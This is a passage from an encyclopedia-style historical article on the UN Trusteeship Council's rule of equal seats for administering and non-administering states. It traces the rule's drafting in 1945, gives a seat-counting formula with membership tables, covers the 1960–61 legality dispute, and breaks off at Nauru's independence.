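# Equal seats for administering and non-administering states on the UN Trusteeship Council

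## The UN trusteeship system and its Council

The states that founded the United Nations in 1945 created the Trusteeship Council, one of the UN's principal organs, to supervise how a small group of governments ran territories that did not yet govern themselves. Each of these trust territories came under UN supervision through an agreement that named the state or states that would run it (the "administering authority"). Article 86 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, required equal numbers of Council seats for states that ran trust territories and states that ran none. The Council has had no territory to supervise since Palau became independent in 1994. According to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council* page, it suspended operations on 1 November of that year and now meets only when needed.

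### From mandates to trust territories

The trusteeship system replaced the mandate system of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. After the First World War, the victorious Allies assigned Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces to individual states to govern as "mandates" under the League's supervision, rather than annexing them. *The Trusteeship Council*, an encyclopedia article, describes three classes of mandate. Class A covered Middle Eastern territories that the Allies thought close to independence, such as Iraq and Syria. Class B covered African territories for which independence was a distant prospect. Class C covered South West Africa and a number of Pacific islands, for which the League's founders saw virtually no prospect even of self-government. According to the same article, nothing in the League's Covenant obliged the governing states to prepare the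 inhabitants for eventual self-determination.

Twelve territories were still under mandate in 1945, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47. Ten of them became trust territories. Palestine did not, because Britain gave up its mandate in 1948 before any trusteeship replaced it. South Africa refused to put South West Africa under the new system, and the territory became independent, as Namibia, only in 1990. The eleventh trust territory was Somaliland, a former Italian colony.

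Article 77 of the Charter also allowed a state to place its own colonies under trusteeship voluntarily, but none did. Ten of the eleven trust territories were former mandates, and the other, Somaliland, was taken from a defeated enemy. Most colonies therefore stayed outside the Council's authority. For these, the governing states accepted only the general declaration in *Chapter XI* of the Charter, which recognised the inhabitants' interests as paramount and made promoting their well-being "a sacred trust".

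Seven states governed the eleven territories. The outcomes below follow the United Nations' *List of former Trust and Non-Self-Governing Territories*.

| Trust territory | Administering state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tanganyika | United Kingdom | Independent 1961, now part of Tanzania |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | Independent 1962 as Rwanda and Burundi |
| Somaliland | Italy | Independent 1960, united with British Somaliland as Somalia |
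| British Togoland | United Kingdom | United with the Gold Coast 1957 to form Ghana |
| French Togoland | France | Independent 1960 as Togo |
| British Cameroons | United Kingdom | North joined Nigeria, south joined Cameroon, 1961 |
| French Cameroons | France | Independent 1960 as Cameroon |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | Independent 1962, now Samoa |
| Nauru | Australia, also for New Zealand and the United Kingdom | Independent 1968 |
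| New Guinea | Australia | Independent 1975 as part of Papua New Guinea |
| Pacific Islands (Marianas, Marshalls, Carolines) | United States | Four separate entities: three changed status in 1990, Palau in 1994 |

### The aims, and the powers of the governing states

Article 76, in Chapter XII of the UN Charter, sets out four aims for the trusteeship system. The first was to further international peace and security. The second was to promote the political, economic, social and educational advancement of the inhabitants, and their "progressive development towards self-government or independence". The third was to encourage respect for human rights without distinction as to race, sex, language or religion. The fourth was to secure equal treatment in social, economic and commercial matters for all UN members and their nationals, so that a governing state could not keep a territory's trade for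 itself.

Most later disputes concerned the second aim. It was an advance on the mandates because it committed the governing states to guide their territories toward self-government or independence. But the drafters did not specify which of the two, and they qualified the goal by each territory's circumstances and the freely expressed wishes of its people. They set no date either. Only Somaliland's agreement had a deadline, with independence to follow after ten years. Elsewhere, a government could fully accept the goal and still maintain, year after year, that the territory was not ready.

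Administering states had full legislative, administrative and judicial authority over their trust territories, but not sovereignty. Most could join a trust territory to a neighbouring colony of their own for customs, taxation or administration, as Belgium did with Ruanda-Urundi and the Belgian Congo, and Australia with New Guinea and Papua. The United Nations' *Article 81*, a survey of practice under that article of the Charter, records that some delegates fought hard against such unions when the General Assembly examined the first eight draft agreements in 1946. Critics including India, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia feared that a trust territory run jointly with a colony would become a colony itself. A motion to delete the provision allowing these unions failed by 20 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. A milder proposal to allow only common services lost by 19 votes to 18. The administering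 states promised in writing not to use such unions to annex a territory or end its trust status.

In the same debates, the states that already held the mandates had the bargaining power, because they wrote the drafts and no agreement could take effect without their consent. A sub-committee voted 9 to 7 to remove a phrase that let New Zealand govern Western Samoa "as an integral part" of its own territory, and New Zealand accepted the change. The sub-committee also voted 8 to 5 to remove words in the New Guinea draft that seemed to make Australia the only judge of whether an administrative union was proper. Australia refused the change, and its sponsor dropped it.

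### How the Council supervised

Articles 87 and 88 of the United Nations' *Chapter XIII* gave the Council three main sources of information once an agreement was in force. Every year each administering state submitted a report based on a questionnaire that the Council had written. A special representative of that state then answered members' questions, usually over several meetings, before the Council debated the territory and adopted conclusions. The Council also accepted petitions from anybody, in any form, including anonymous letters and telegrams. The United Nations' *Article 87*, a survey of the Council's practice in the mid-1950s, reports that it had dealt individually with 2,624 petitions by August 1956. The Council also sent out visiting missions, normally of two people from administering members and two from non-administering members. According to a later edition of the United Nations'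 *Article 87*, one mission a year went to East Africa, West Africa or the Pacific in turn, so each territory received a visit about every three years.

These procedures worked well only if the government under review cooperated. Article 87 required the Council to agree the timing of visits with the administering authority and to examine petitions in consultation with it. The government commonly sent written observations on a petition, and the Council replied by drawing the petitioner's attention to them. In 1961 the Soviet delegate complained that the whole procedure had become a mere formality. He was arguing to abolish the petitions committee, but the routine he described matches the United Nations account of the committee's usual draft replies.

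The volume of communications was also a problem. The 1955 mission to the two Togolands received more than 200,000, most of them slogans for or against unification. The Council picked 506 of the more than 33,000 from the French Cameroons for individual examination.

In early 1955, France disputed the scope of the Council's power to visit trust territories. The General Assembly had asked for a special mission to study whether the two Togolands should unite. The French delegate objected that the Charter permitted only periodic visits, and offered to let the regular mission due that year take on the study. The other members gave way and rewrote their proposal on France's terms. The Council adopted it by 11 votes to none with one abstention, and the study went ahead.

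The Council could only make recommendations. Articles 87 and 88 gave it no power to issue orders, replace officials or take a territory away. After a visiting mission reported, the Council would "invite" the administering authority to consider the mission's conclusions carefully. A British delegate named Thomas gave the legal theory behind this when he objected to a draft rule of procedure that he found too broad. According to the UN record of the meeting, he described the essence of the system as an agreement between the UN and the administering authority.

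The Council's recommendations had some value. The Council published its reports, and under each heading the Secretariat set the earlier recommendations beside the administering government's account of what it had done about them. A government that had done nothing had to explain itself again the next year, in public, to the same critics. The pressure this created depended a good deal on what the Council had been willing to recommend.

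### The bodies above the Council

The Council was subject to a higher authority on every territory. For ten of the eleven, this was the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote. Article 85 gave the Assembly the UN's powers over these territories, with the Council assisting under its authority. In practice the Assembly left nearly all the routine work to the Council, but it discussed the Council's report every year, and its Fourth Committee, which handled trusteeship and colonial questions, heard some petitioners directly.

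The Pacific Islands, which Japan had held under a League mandate and the United States had taken during the war, were treated differently. Under Articles 82 and 83, an agreement could designate a territory as a "strategic area", in which case the Security Council took the place of the Assembly. The United States asked for that status and was the only state ever to obtain it. The arrangement gave it an advantage as the governing power because it held a veto in the Security Council but had only one vote among many in the Assembly.

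The United Nations' *Article 83*, another survey in the same series, describes how the Security Council handled the American draft agreement in 1947. One member proposed letting the Security Council amend or end the agreement by its own decision. The American delegate said he would not veto the proposal, because his government was both a party to the agreement and a judge of it, but that the United States could withdraw its draft if the proposal passed. The proposal failed. The approved text allowed the United States to close areas for security reasons and to decide how far UN supervision applied inside them. The United States used that power to keep visiting missions out of Eniwetok and Bikini, the two atolls where it tested nuclear weapons.

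In March 1949 the Security Council voted 8 to none, with 3 abstentions, to ask the Trusteeship Council to carry out the ordinary supervision of the islands on its behalf. The Trusteeship Council then treated the territory much like the others, with annual reports, petitions and missions. But in the years that followed, the Secretariat circulated the Council's reports on the islands to Security Council members only for information, and the Security Council did not discuss them. The Trusteeship Council was therefore in effect the only UN body that examined the evidence on the islands.

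### Why the seats mattered

Article 86 required the Council to have equal numbers of states that governed trust territories and states that did not. The General Assembly elected extra members where the second group fell short. In *Conditions Necessary for the Constitution of the Trusteeship Council* (1946), the UN Secretariat advised that the Council could come into being only once the two groups were equal in number or an election could make them equal.

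The Council's membership mattered more because its members were governments, not independent experts, and had no fixed standard to apply. Each government had to send a "specially qualified" person, but that person represented the state, whereas members of the League's Permanent Mandates Commission had served as individuals. Whether a territory was advancing fast enough towards self-government was a matter of judgement, and a state with territories of its own had an obvious interest in how the Council judged those of other states. The voting rule in Article 89 did not require a member to stand aside when the Council considered that member's own territory.

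That article gave each member one vote and required decisions to have a majority of those present and voting. If all members voted and each side held together, neither could pass a decision. Critics of a colonial government needed at least one administering member to join them or abstain, and its defenders needed at least one non-administering member to do the same. Because the Council had no power to command, these votes settled most of what it could do: how to word a criticism, what instructions to give a mission, and which petitioners to hear.

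In the summer of 1955, a petitioner from the French Cameroons asked the Council to reconsider his request to speak, which had already failed once. The members split six to six on whether to hear him, and he did not get a hearing.

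## Why the Charter gave both sides equal seats

The rule that split the Council six to six in 1955 came out of the San Francisco conference of April to June 1945, where fifty governments negotiated the Charter. They had no agreed text on trusteeship to start from. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals, the great powers' 1944 outline for the new organisation, left colonies out. At Yalta in February 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders settled little beyond which kinds of territory could come under the system. They left the details to the five future permanent members of the Security Council, who were supposed to hold talks before the conference. Gilchrist, a conference official, wrote in *Colonial Questions at the San Francisco Conference* (1945) that these talks began only after the delegations had arrived, so the five powers had to negotiate with one another and with everyone else at the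 same time.

One of the Yalta terms ruled out any discussion of specific territories, both in the preliminary talks and at the conference. According to the *Memorandum of Meeting on Trusteeship* (1945), the French delegates complained several times at the first five-power meeting, on 30 April, that it was hard to discuss machinery without knowing which territories it was for. Without knowing how many states would run trust territories, delegates could not sensibly propose a fixed number of seats for them. This is probably part of the reason why Article 86 contains a formula, whereas the Charter's article on the Security Council contained a number.

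### The six proposals

The American delegation approved its draft on 26 April. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Nineteenth Meeting of the United States Delegation (A)* (1945), Leo Pasvolsky, the official who took the delegates through it, explained that states administering trust territories would sit permanently on the Council. On 30 April, Commander Harold Stassen, who handled trusteeship for the delegation, showed the draft to the other four powers, none of which had brought its own.

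Six governments then put full proposals before the conference. The Australian, French and American texts came out on 5 May, the British on 6 May, the Chinese on 10 May and the Soviet on 11 May. Gilchrist wrote that the French, British and Chinese papers all followed the American pattern, and that the Soviet paper was a set of amendments to the American draft.

The United States, France and China suggested the same arrangement for the Trusteeship Council's membership. In their 1949 commentary on the Charter, the political scientists Leland Goodrich and Edvard Hambro pointed out that this arrangement could have left one or more permanent members of the Security Council without a seat. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* (1969), a law journal article that quotes them, gives this as the apparent reason the Soviet Union objected to the three drafts. The Soviet Union wanted every permanent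 member to have a seat, whether or not it administered a territory.

Britain does not appear in that group of three, and its recorded objections to the American draft concerned other matters. On 4 April, according to the *Minutes of British Commonwealth Meeting*, it had told the Commonwealth governments that it would accept a continued mandate system in which a single state ran each territory. In May it objected to the separate category of strategic areas and to letting inhabitants petition the UN.

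The Australian proposal differed most from the rest. It provided for stricter supervision and placing colonies under trusteeship without the consent of the states that owned them. Australia's external affairs minister, Herbert Evatt, also wanted experts to do the supervising. In a message home, *Evatt to Department of External Affairs*, he reported that the conference had accepted the principle of an "International Expert Body". This overstated the result, since the Council's seats went to governments.

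### Why the Soviet Union wanted a guaranteed seat

The gap mattered most to the Soviet Union and China, which held no mandates in 1945. A great power could miss out on a seat only if the places for states without trust territories were limited and open to competition. The Soviet Union would then have depended on other governments to choose it, and it had few allies in the organisation.

The United States had a similar problem, although the minutes of 26 April don't show anyone raising it. It had not promised to put the Pacific islands it had taken from Japan under trusteeship. Admiral Willson, one of the delegation's military advisers, assured the senators that nothing in the draft would stop the United States from taking an island outright. Stassen agreed that the choice was a matter of national policy, though he hoped the islands would go under the system. If the United States had annexed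 them, it would have run no trust territory, and its own draft would have guaranteed it no seat. Giving every permanent member a seat removed that risk for both the United States and the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union wanted more than a place from which to criticise colonial governments. Abe Fortas, an American official at the five-power meeting of 30 April, had the impression that it would insist on being a party to every trusteeship arrangement in the Pacific. In a letter of 20 June, the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, wrote that he had told Stassen on 9 June that his government wished to acquire a trust territory of its own. It never got one, and it sat with the non-administering members for the whole of the Council's working life. With a territory it would have sat with the administering members, so a guaranteed seat suited it in either role.

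### How the five powers combined two principles

On 15 May Stassen gave the conference's trusteeship committee, Committee II/4, a working paper that the Americans had drawn up after consulting other delegations. Peter Fraser, the prime minister of New Zealand, chaired the committee, which began debating the paper two days later. Three weeks after that, the five powers still had not agreed on the Council's membership. It was one of three points still open on the morning of 8 June, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945). The other two were the wording on self-determination and a paragraph that the Soviet Union wanted to delete. Stassen had already told Gromyko what the United States would do if there was no agreement before the committee met that evening.

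They agreed on all three points that afternoon, in a meeting that ended at half past six, and the committee convened at eight. The disputed paragraph survived and the Soviet Union got its guaranteed seat. This may have been a trade, but the American minutes do not record one.

The text that resulted became Article 86 of the United Nations Charter, and it fills the Council in three steps:

- Every UN member that administers a trust territory has a seat.
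- So does each of the five states named in Article 23 as permanent members of the Security Council, if it does not already have one as an administering state.
- The General Assembly then elects as many other members, for three-year terms, as it takes to make the two sides equal.

The Assembly can adjust the balance only in the third step, because the first two depend on facts it does not control. In that step it can elect only non-administering states, since every administering state already has a seat under the first.

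The Evening Post's *Trusteeship System* (1945), a New Zealand newspaper report on the committee's night sitting, listed six states as likely to hold seats because of their mandates: Britain, the United States, France, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. (It left out Belgium, which also held a mandate.) The non-administering states would then need six seats too. The Soviet Union and China would take two of these as great powers, and the Assembly would fill the other four.

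The equality rule fixed the number of non-administering states on the Council, and the great-power guarantee determined who some of them would be. In this example, two of the six members supervising the colonial governments held their seats because they were permanent members of the Security Council, which left the General Assembly four seats to fill instead of six.

### The Egyptian amendment

Egypt challenged the permanent members' automatic seats with an amendment in Committee II/4 on the evening of 8 June, and Australia also opposed the guarantee. If those seats had been removed and the equality rule kept, the Assembly would have elected all six non-administering members in the newspaper's example. The Soviet Union and China could still have won seats, but only by election, and the Assembly could have replaced them after three years.

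The committee rejected the amendment and adopted the five powers' text as the United States had submitted it. Ruth Russell and Jeannette Muther, in a passage from *A History of the United Nations Charter* (1958) quoted in *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council*, described the committee as "evidently accepting the ultimatum". In their reading, the great powers' answer implied that wisdom went with power, and no delegate openly challenged the idea.

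The word "evidently" marks this as an interpretation of why the delegates voted as they did, but it has support from the American side. Stassen told his colleagues the next morning that Australia and Egypt had opposed the permanent members' seats, and that the measure passed by 32 votes to 5 after he used "strong tactics". The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) do not record what the tactics were. Stassen was reporting a success to his own delegation and had some reason to play up his part in it. Still, neither account suggests that the great powers won by showing that their presence would improve supervision.

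Two Latin American representatives told Stassen before the meeting that they wanted to help him push the five-power agreements through, which surprised him. Latin American delegations contributed little to the committee's debates, according to Gilchrist, but they were the largest regional group at the conference.

The Canadian delegate gave a more polite justification on 20 June, when the committee's work came before its parent body, Commission II. He said the five states had permanent places on the Trusteeship Council "by virtue of their world-wide interests". This is an argument for giving great powers a say in colonial questions generally, but it has little bearing on whether they would be good judges of how a particular territory was run, such as the school system in Tanganyika.

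The committee's recorded dispute over seats was between great powers and smaller states, not between the two sides that Article 86 was supposed to balance. On 8 June, Australia, which held a mandate, and Egypt, which did not, opposed the same clause. The five powers that defended it included Britain and France, which ran mandated territories, and the Soviet Union and China, which ran none. The dispute is therefore good evidence of why the permanent members got guaranteed places, but much weaker evidence of why the two sides got equal numbers.

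### What each side gained from equality

The usual explanation for equal numbers is that administering states feared being outvoted by governments with no responsibility for the territories, while the other states feared that colonial powers would supervise themselves. Both fears are plausible, but the evidence for them from 1945 is mostly indirect.

There is good evidence that some administering states disliked outside supervision. On 9 May Stassen reported that Britain and France opposed both the right of petition and the right to investigate conditions in the territories. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Thirty-Fourth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record his promise to stand firm on petitions and to insist on "some right of inspection". Gilchrist wrote that when the Charter's general declaration on colonies was being drafted, the delegates of one "sensitive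 colonial power" made the committee remove the words "they undertake" because their government would not take part in a joint pledge. Governments this wary of petitions and pledges had an obvious reason to want half the votes on the body that would handle them, but it is an inference that their objections led to the equality rule.

The voting rules strengthen the inference. The League's Permanent Mandates Commission decided by simple majority, and nationals of the mandatory powers had to be a minority of its members. However, the League Council and Assembly could act only by unanimity, so a governing state with a seat on either could block a decision it disliked. The Charter removed that protection in the General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority was enough and most members had no colonies. If the Trusteeship Council had copied the commission's balance, the administering states could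 have been outvoted under simple majority voting whenever the other members agreed. Equal numbers protected them from defeat as long as they voted together.

Every administering state was going to have a seat automatically. By the newspaper's estimate, a Council without a balancing rule would have had six administering members and only two other great powers with guaranteed seats, so the six could have passed whatever they liked. Equal seats prevented this, but gave non-administering states a weaker position than outsiders had under the League, where people from the governing states had to be a minority on the commission. The administering states therefore did better than under the League's membership rule, while the other states gained mainly by comparison with a Council that had no balancing rule.

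A Soviet delegate gave the plainest statement of the non-administering states' motive in November 1967, 22 years after the conference. He told the Trusteeship Council that the rule "was intended to prevent the first group of Powers from outnumbering the second", the first group being the administering states. This fits the numbers in 1945, but he had a reason to describe the rule as protecting only one side, because non-administering members were by then the larger group and he was arguing against any change to Article 86. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* points out that another Soviet delegate had said in 1959 that a Council with unequal sides "cannot be permitted".

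Another later explanation is that equal numbers would make members moderate, since neither side could win a vote alone. In *The Future Composition of the Trusteeship Council* (1959), the writer Sydney Bailey credited the rule with this effect, but he was judging how the Council had worked in practice, so his view is not evidence of what the drafters wanted. He also observed that the drafters seemed not to have foreseen what would happen to the balance once trust territories began to leave the system.

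## How the seats were counted, and why equality ended

Sydney Bailey observed in *The Future Composition of the Trusteeship Council* that the drafters had not foreseen how independence would affect the balance between administering and non-administering states. The United Nations Secretariat advised in 1946 that the Council had no fixed size, because its membership depended on how many states administered trust territories at the time. Elections could keep the two sides equal while many states did so, but not once the number fell far enough.

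### The formula

Let *k* be the number of permanent members that administer a trust territory, and *m* the number of other UN members that do. Then:

- administering members = *k* + *m*
- permanent members on the non-administering side = 5 − *k*
- elected members needed for equality = (*k* + *m*) − (5 − *k*) = 2*k* + *m* − 5

If the last figure is positive, the Assembly elects that many states, and the Council has 2(*k* + *m*) members. If it is zero, the sides are already equal and the Assembly elects nobody. If it is negative, the permanent members without territories outnumber all the administering states. The Assembly cannot correct this, because it can only elect more non-administering states. Equality is therefore possible only if 2*k* + *m* is at least 5.

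The *k* counts twice because a permanent member has a seat whether or not it administers a trust territory. If a state like Belgium, which is not a permanent member, takes on its first trust territory, the administering side grows by one and the Assembly elects one more state to match. If the United States does so, the administering side grows by one and the other side shrinks by one, so the Assembly has to elect two more.

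James Murray, in *The United Nations Trusteeship System* (1957), calculated that equality required at least three administering states, and that three were enough only if at least two were permanent members. The formula gives the same result. Two administering states are too few, because 2*k* + *m* is then at most 4. With three, 2*k* + *m* equals *k* + 3, which reaches 5 only when *k* is at least 2. If only one administering state is a permanent member, equality requires four, and if none is, it requires five.

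*The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* quotes D. W. Bowett's warning in *The Law of International Institutions* (1963) that the system would become unworkable once there were fewer administering states than permanent members of the Security Council without trust territories. Bowett thought this might well happen because the trusteeship system was "self-liquidating", as each territory that became independent could take a state off the administering side.

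### The Council's membership, 1947 to 1994

The table applies the formula to the Council's actual members. Its balances for 1960 to 1962 and for February 1968 match the counts in a legal study by the UN Secretary-General, which appears in the *Special Report of the Trusteeship Council* (1967).

| Date | Administering members | Permanent members without territories | Elected members | Elected members needed (2*k* + *m* − 5) | Administering to non-administering |
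|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1947 | Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand, United Kingdom | China, Soviet Union, United States | Iraq, Mexico | 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 | 5–5 |
| November 1947 | Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | China, Soviet Union | Costa Rica, Iraq, Mexico, Philippines | 6 + 3 − 5 = 4 | 6–6 |
| 1957 | Australia, Belgium, France, Italy, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | China, Soviet Union | Burma, Guatemala, Haiti, India, Syria | 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 | 7–7 |
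| May 1960 | Australia, Belgium, Italy, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | China, France, Soviet Union | Bolivia, Burma, India, Paraguay, United Arab Republic | 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 | 6–8 |
| June 1961 | Australia, Belgium, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | China, France, Soviet Union | Bolivia, Burma, India, Paraguay, United Arab Republic | 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 | 5–8 |
| Early 1962 | Australia, Belgium, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | China, France, Soviet Union | Bolivia, India | 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 | 5–5 |
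| July 1962 | Australia, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | China, France, Soviet Union | Bolivia, India | 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 | 4–5 |
| November 1967 | Australia, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | China, France, Soviet Union | Liberia | 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 | 4–4 |
| February 1968 | Australia, United States | China, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom | Liberia | 2 + 1 − 5 = −2 | 2–5 |
| 1969 | Australia, United States | China, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom | None | 2 + 1 − 5 = −2 | 2–4 |
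| After New Guinea's independence in 1975 | United States | China, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom | None | 2 + 0 − 5 = −3 | 1–4 |
| After Palau's independence in 1994 | None | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | None | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 | 0–5 |

The first Council had ten seats, although the Soviet Union left its seat empty in the spring of 1947. The United States began as a non-administering member. It became an administering member on 8 July 1947, when it ratified the agreement for the Pacific Islands, according to a New Zealand report in the online archive Papers Past. The Assembly then had two seats to fill.

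Filling the two seats took ten ballots, because a winner needed two-thirds of the votes. The leading candidates were the Philippines, Costa Rica, Norway and Siam (now Thailand), but none of them won enough votes on 1 October or 20 October. On 13 November the Philippines won the first seat with 41 votes on the eighth ballot, which left Costa Rica and Norway to compete for the second. Costa Rica led by 33 votes to 24 on the ninth ballot, five votes short of two-thirds. Norway then withdrew to save the Assembly's time, and Costa Rica won with 46 votes on the tenth.

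From July to November, therefore, the Council had six administering members and four others, at least on paper. The Assembly could correct this imbalance by electing more non-administering states. It could not use elections to correct the imbalances of the 1960s, in which non-administering states outnumbered administering ones.

The Council reached its largest size, fourteen members, when Italy took a seat. Italy had administered Somaliland since 1950, but Article 86 gives seats only to UN members, and Italy did not join the UN until December 1955. The United Nations' *Article 86*, a survey of practice in the later 1950s, lists all fourteen members.

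Elected states could stand again when their terms ended. The Assembly re-elected Haiti and India in December 1956. In October 1958 it re-elected Burma and the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria that had taken over Syria's seat that March, and replaced Guatemala with Paraguay. Every elected member in the table before Liberia came from Asia, the Arab world or Latin America, as did the elected members in February 1951 (Argentina, the Dominican Republic, Iraq and Thailand). Although Article 86 contained no rule about regions, the Assembly used the elected seats to bring in regions that had no administering state.

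Council members also argued for years over which government should occupy China's seat. The Republic of China, which had retreated to Taiwan in 1949, held it throughout the 1950s and 1960s. At each of the six regular sessions that the survey covers, the Soviet delegate asked for a separate vote on that government's credentials. The Council refused five times by 10 votes to 4, and the sixth time by 9 to 4 with one abstention. By November 1967, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *1323rd Meeting* (1967), France also held that the seat belonged to the People's Republic, while the United States still supported the government on Taiwan. The dispute did not affect the balance between administering and non-administering states, since neither government administered a trust territory.

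### Equal numbers on the committees

Article 86 applied only to the Council itself, but the Council also gave administering and non-administering members equal numbers on its committees, even after its own membership became unequal. The United Nations' *Index to Proceedings of the Trusteeship Council* (1961) lists the committees of that summer, when the Council had five administering members and eight non-administering members. The committee on petitions had three administering members (Belgium, the United Kingdom and the United States) and three non-administering members (China, India and the Soviet Union). The committees that drafted the Council's conclusions on Nauru, New Guinea and the Pacific Islands each had two members from each side.

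Committee seats had caused a dispute ten years earlier. By February 1951 the Philippines' term on the Council had ended, but it still sat on the standing committee that monitored unions between trust territories and neighbouring colonies. Belgium proposed that Thailand replace it. Argentina accepted Thailand but wanted states outside the Council to have every chance to take part in its work, and suggested keeping the Philippines on for a fixed period. Iraq also saw value in the Philippines' long experience.

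The UN Trusteeship Council's *319th Meeting* (1951) records that Belgium opposed an exception, arguing that a state outside the Council would miss the examination of the annual reports and so lack the background for committee work. Australia warned that, after a few such exceptions, the committee's non-administering members might all come from outside the Council. Britain, France and China also opposed an exception. The Council then adopted a compromise offered by Argentina, under which the President would propose new members for a committee at the next regular session whenever a change in the Council's membership affected it. The Belgian delegate said the Council already did this for its other committees.

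Only elected members could lose a seat in this way. An administering state stayed on the Council for as long as it administered a trust territory, and the permanent members stayed regardless. The two sides had equal numbers but not always equal experience. In the debate, the Thai delegate said his country would abstain because it was new to the Council's work. Re-election reduced this difference, though. Iraq had been on the Council since it was formed, and India and Haiti each served more than one term.

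### How independence upset the balance

Belgium lost its seat when its only trust territory became independent in 1962, which reduced by one the number of elected members needed to keep the two sides equal. France lost its last trust territory in 1960, but as a permanent member of the Security Council it stayed on the Trusteeship Council and moved to the non-administering side, which reduced the number needed by two.

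French administration of Togoland ended on 27 April 1960, and Italian administration of Somaliland ended on 1 July. These two changes reduced the number of elected members needed for equality from five to two. But all five elected seats were filled, and the Charter set their terms at three years. Burma, Paraguay and the United Arab Republic had been elected to serve until the end of 1961, and Bolivia and India until the end of 1962.

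The Assembly had seen the problem coming. On 12 December 1959, when it had two of the five seats to fill, it could have left one or both of them empty. The effect of each choice would have been as follows:

| Seats filled in December 1959 | January to 27 April 1960 | 28 April to 30 June 1960 | From 1 July 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7–7 | 6–8 | 5–8 |
| One | 7–6 | 6–7 | 5–7 |
| Neither | 7–5 | 6–6 | 5–6 |

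The Assembly filled both seats. No choice would have kept the sides equal all year. Leaving both seats empty would have come closer to equality from April onwards, but would first have given the administering states a majority for almost four months.

UN sources differ on how to classify France after it stopped administering a trust territory. The Secretary-General's study put France with the non-administering members from 28 April 1960. The UN library's index for 1961 still listed it as an administering member, which would make the balance that year six administering members to seven non-administering, instead of five to eight. The Secretary-General's count fits Article 86 better, because France no longer administered a trust territory. France still had colonies elsewhere, but Article 86 took no account of them.

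A political count of the seats could differ from this one. In the UN General Assembly's *979th Plenary Meeting* (1961), the Soviet delegate, Lapin, claimed that the colonial powers had a majority on the Council. They had five of the thirteen seats by the Secretary-General's count and six by the library's, so his claim is correct only if he also counted other members as their supporters, as another Soviet delegate explicitly did in 1967.

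### The dispute over whether the Council was lawful

Article 86 mentions equality only in its sub-paragraph on elections, which provides for as many elected members "as may be necessary to ensure" that the two sides are equal. Delegates and lawyers disagreed about whether this only set the number of states the Assembly had to elect or was a condition the Council had to meet at all times.

Charmian Edwards Toussaint took the narrower view in *The Trusteeship System of the United Nations* (1956), which Bailey quotes at length. On this reading, equality matters only when the Assembly is considering whether to elect additional members. The clause applies when the administering states are in the majority, to restore the balance, and an unequal Council does not in itself violate Article 86.

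Pakistan's delegate, Husain, took the opposite view in the Assembly's debate of December 1959, saying that a Council without equal sides was "not a Trusteeship Council, but something else". If he was right, every decision of an unequal Council was open to challenge, including its recommendations for a territory's independence.

In the *British Year Book of International Law* for 1960, Theodor Meron argued from UN practice rather than the text of the Charter. He surveyed how the UN had filled the Council's seats and concluded that nobody had ever treated a temporary lack of equality as making the Council illegal. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* quotes this conclusion with added emphasis on the word "temporary". The word matters because a practice of tolerating short periods of inequality is weak support for permanent inequality.

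The text supports Toussaint's reading, but that reading explains less about 1960 than it first appears to. Without any elected members, the Council of May 1960 would have had six administering states and three others. The condition that Toussaint identified was therefore present, and three elected members would have satisfied it, but the Council had five. The difficulty that year was a conflict between two parts of the same sub-paragraph, one requiring equal sides and the other giving elected members three-year terms. Australia's delegate, Plimsoll, described it this way in April 1961.

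Tunisia had tried to prevent the conflict with a draft resolution in December 1959, which Australia supported but the Assembly did not adopt. In August 1960 the Secretary-General told the Assembly in a note that the Council was "presently not composed in accordance with the provisions of Article 86". The Assembly took up the matter again on 7 April 1961, when its president, Frederick Boland of Ireland, proposed leaving the Council's thirteen members in place until the end of the year, when three elected terms would expire and the sides would be equal again.

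Tunisia's delegate, Mongi Slim, replied that some elected members should already have left, "voluntarily or otherwise". He called the Council's position illegal and warned that this could impair the validity of its decisions. Pakistan supported him by reading out the Secretary-General's note. Nigeria complained that other delegations had made the arrangement without consulting the African and Asian states. None of the three administered a trust territory, so they were objecting to a surplus of non-administering members, the group they would have belonged to. They are therefore unlikely to have objected just to gain votes.

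Plimsoll replied that the arrangement was not a dangerous precedent because every member of the Council, including all five permanent members, accepted it. This was a good reason to expect no trouble from the Council's members, but it did not answer Slim's objection, since members of a body cannot make its composition lawful just by agreeing to it. The Assembly noted the reservations and approved the arrangement without a vote. Three days later the Council met with its thirteen members and adopted a resolution on the plebiscites in the British Cameroons, which Bolivia and India had drafted.

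Bailey pointed out in 1959 that the Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on Article 86, though he suspected that delegations might force the issue before the Court could reply. The issue was resolved when the terms of Burma, Paraguay and the United Arab Republic expired, leaving the Council with five members on each side. Belgium's departure in July 1962 made the sides unequal again, at five to four, but by November 1967 a single elected member, Liberia, was enough to make them equal at four each.

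### Nauru's independence in 1968

The last period of equality depended on Nauru, an island of about 3,000 people. The UN counted all three governments named in Nauru's trusteeship agreement (Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) as administering members, and by 1962 New Zealand and the United Kingdom had no other trust territory.

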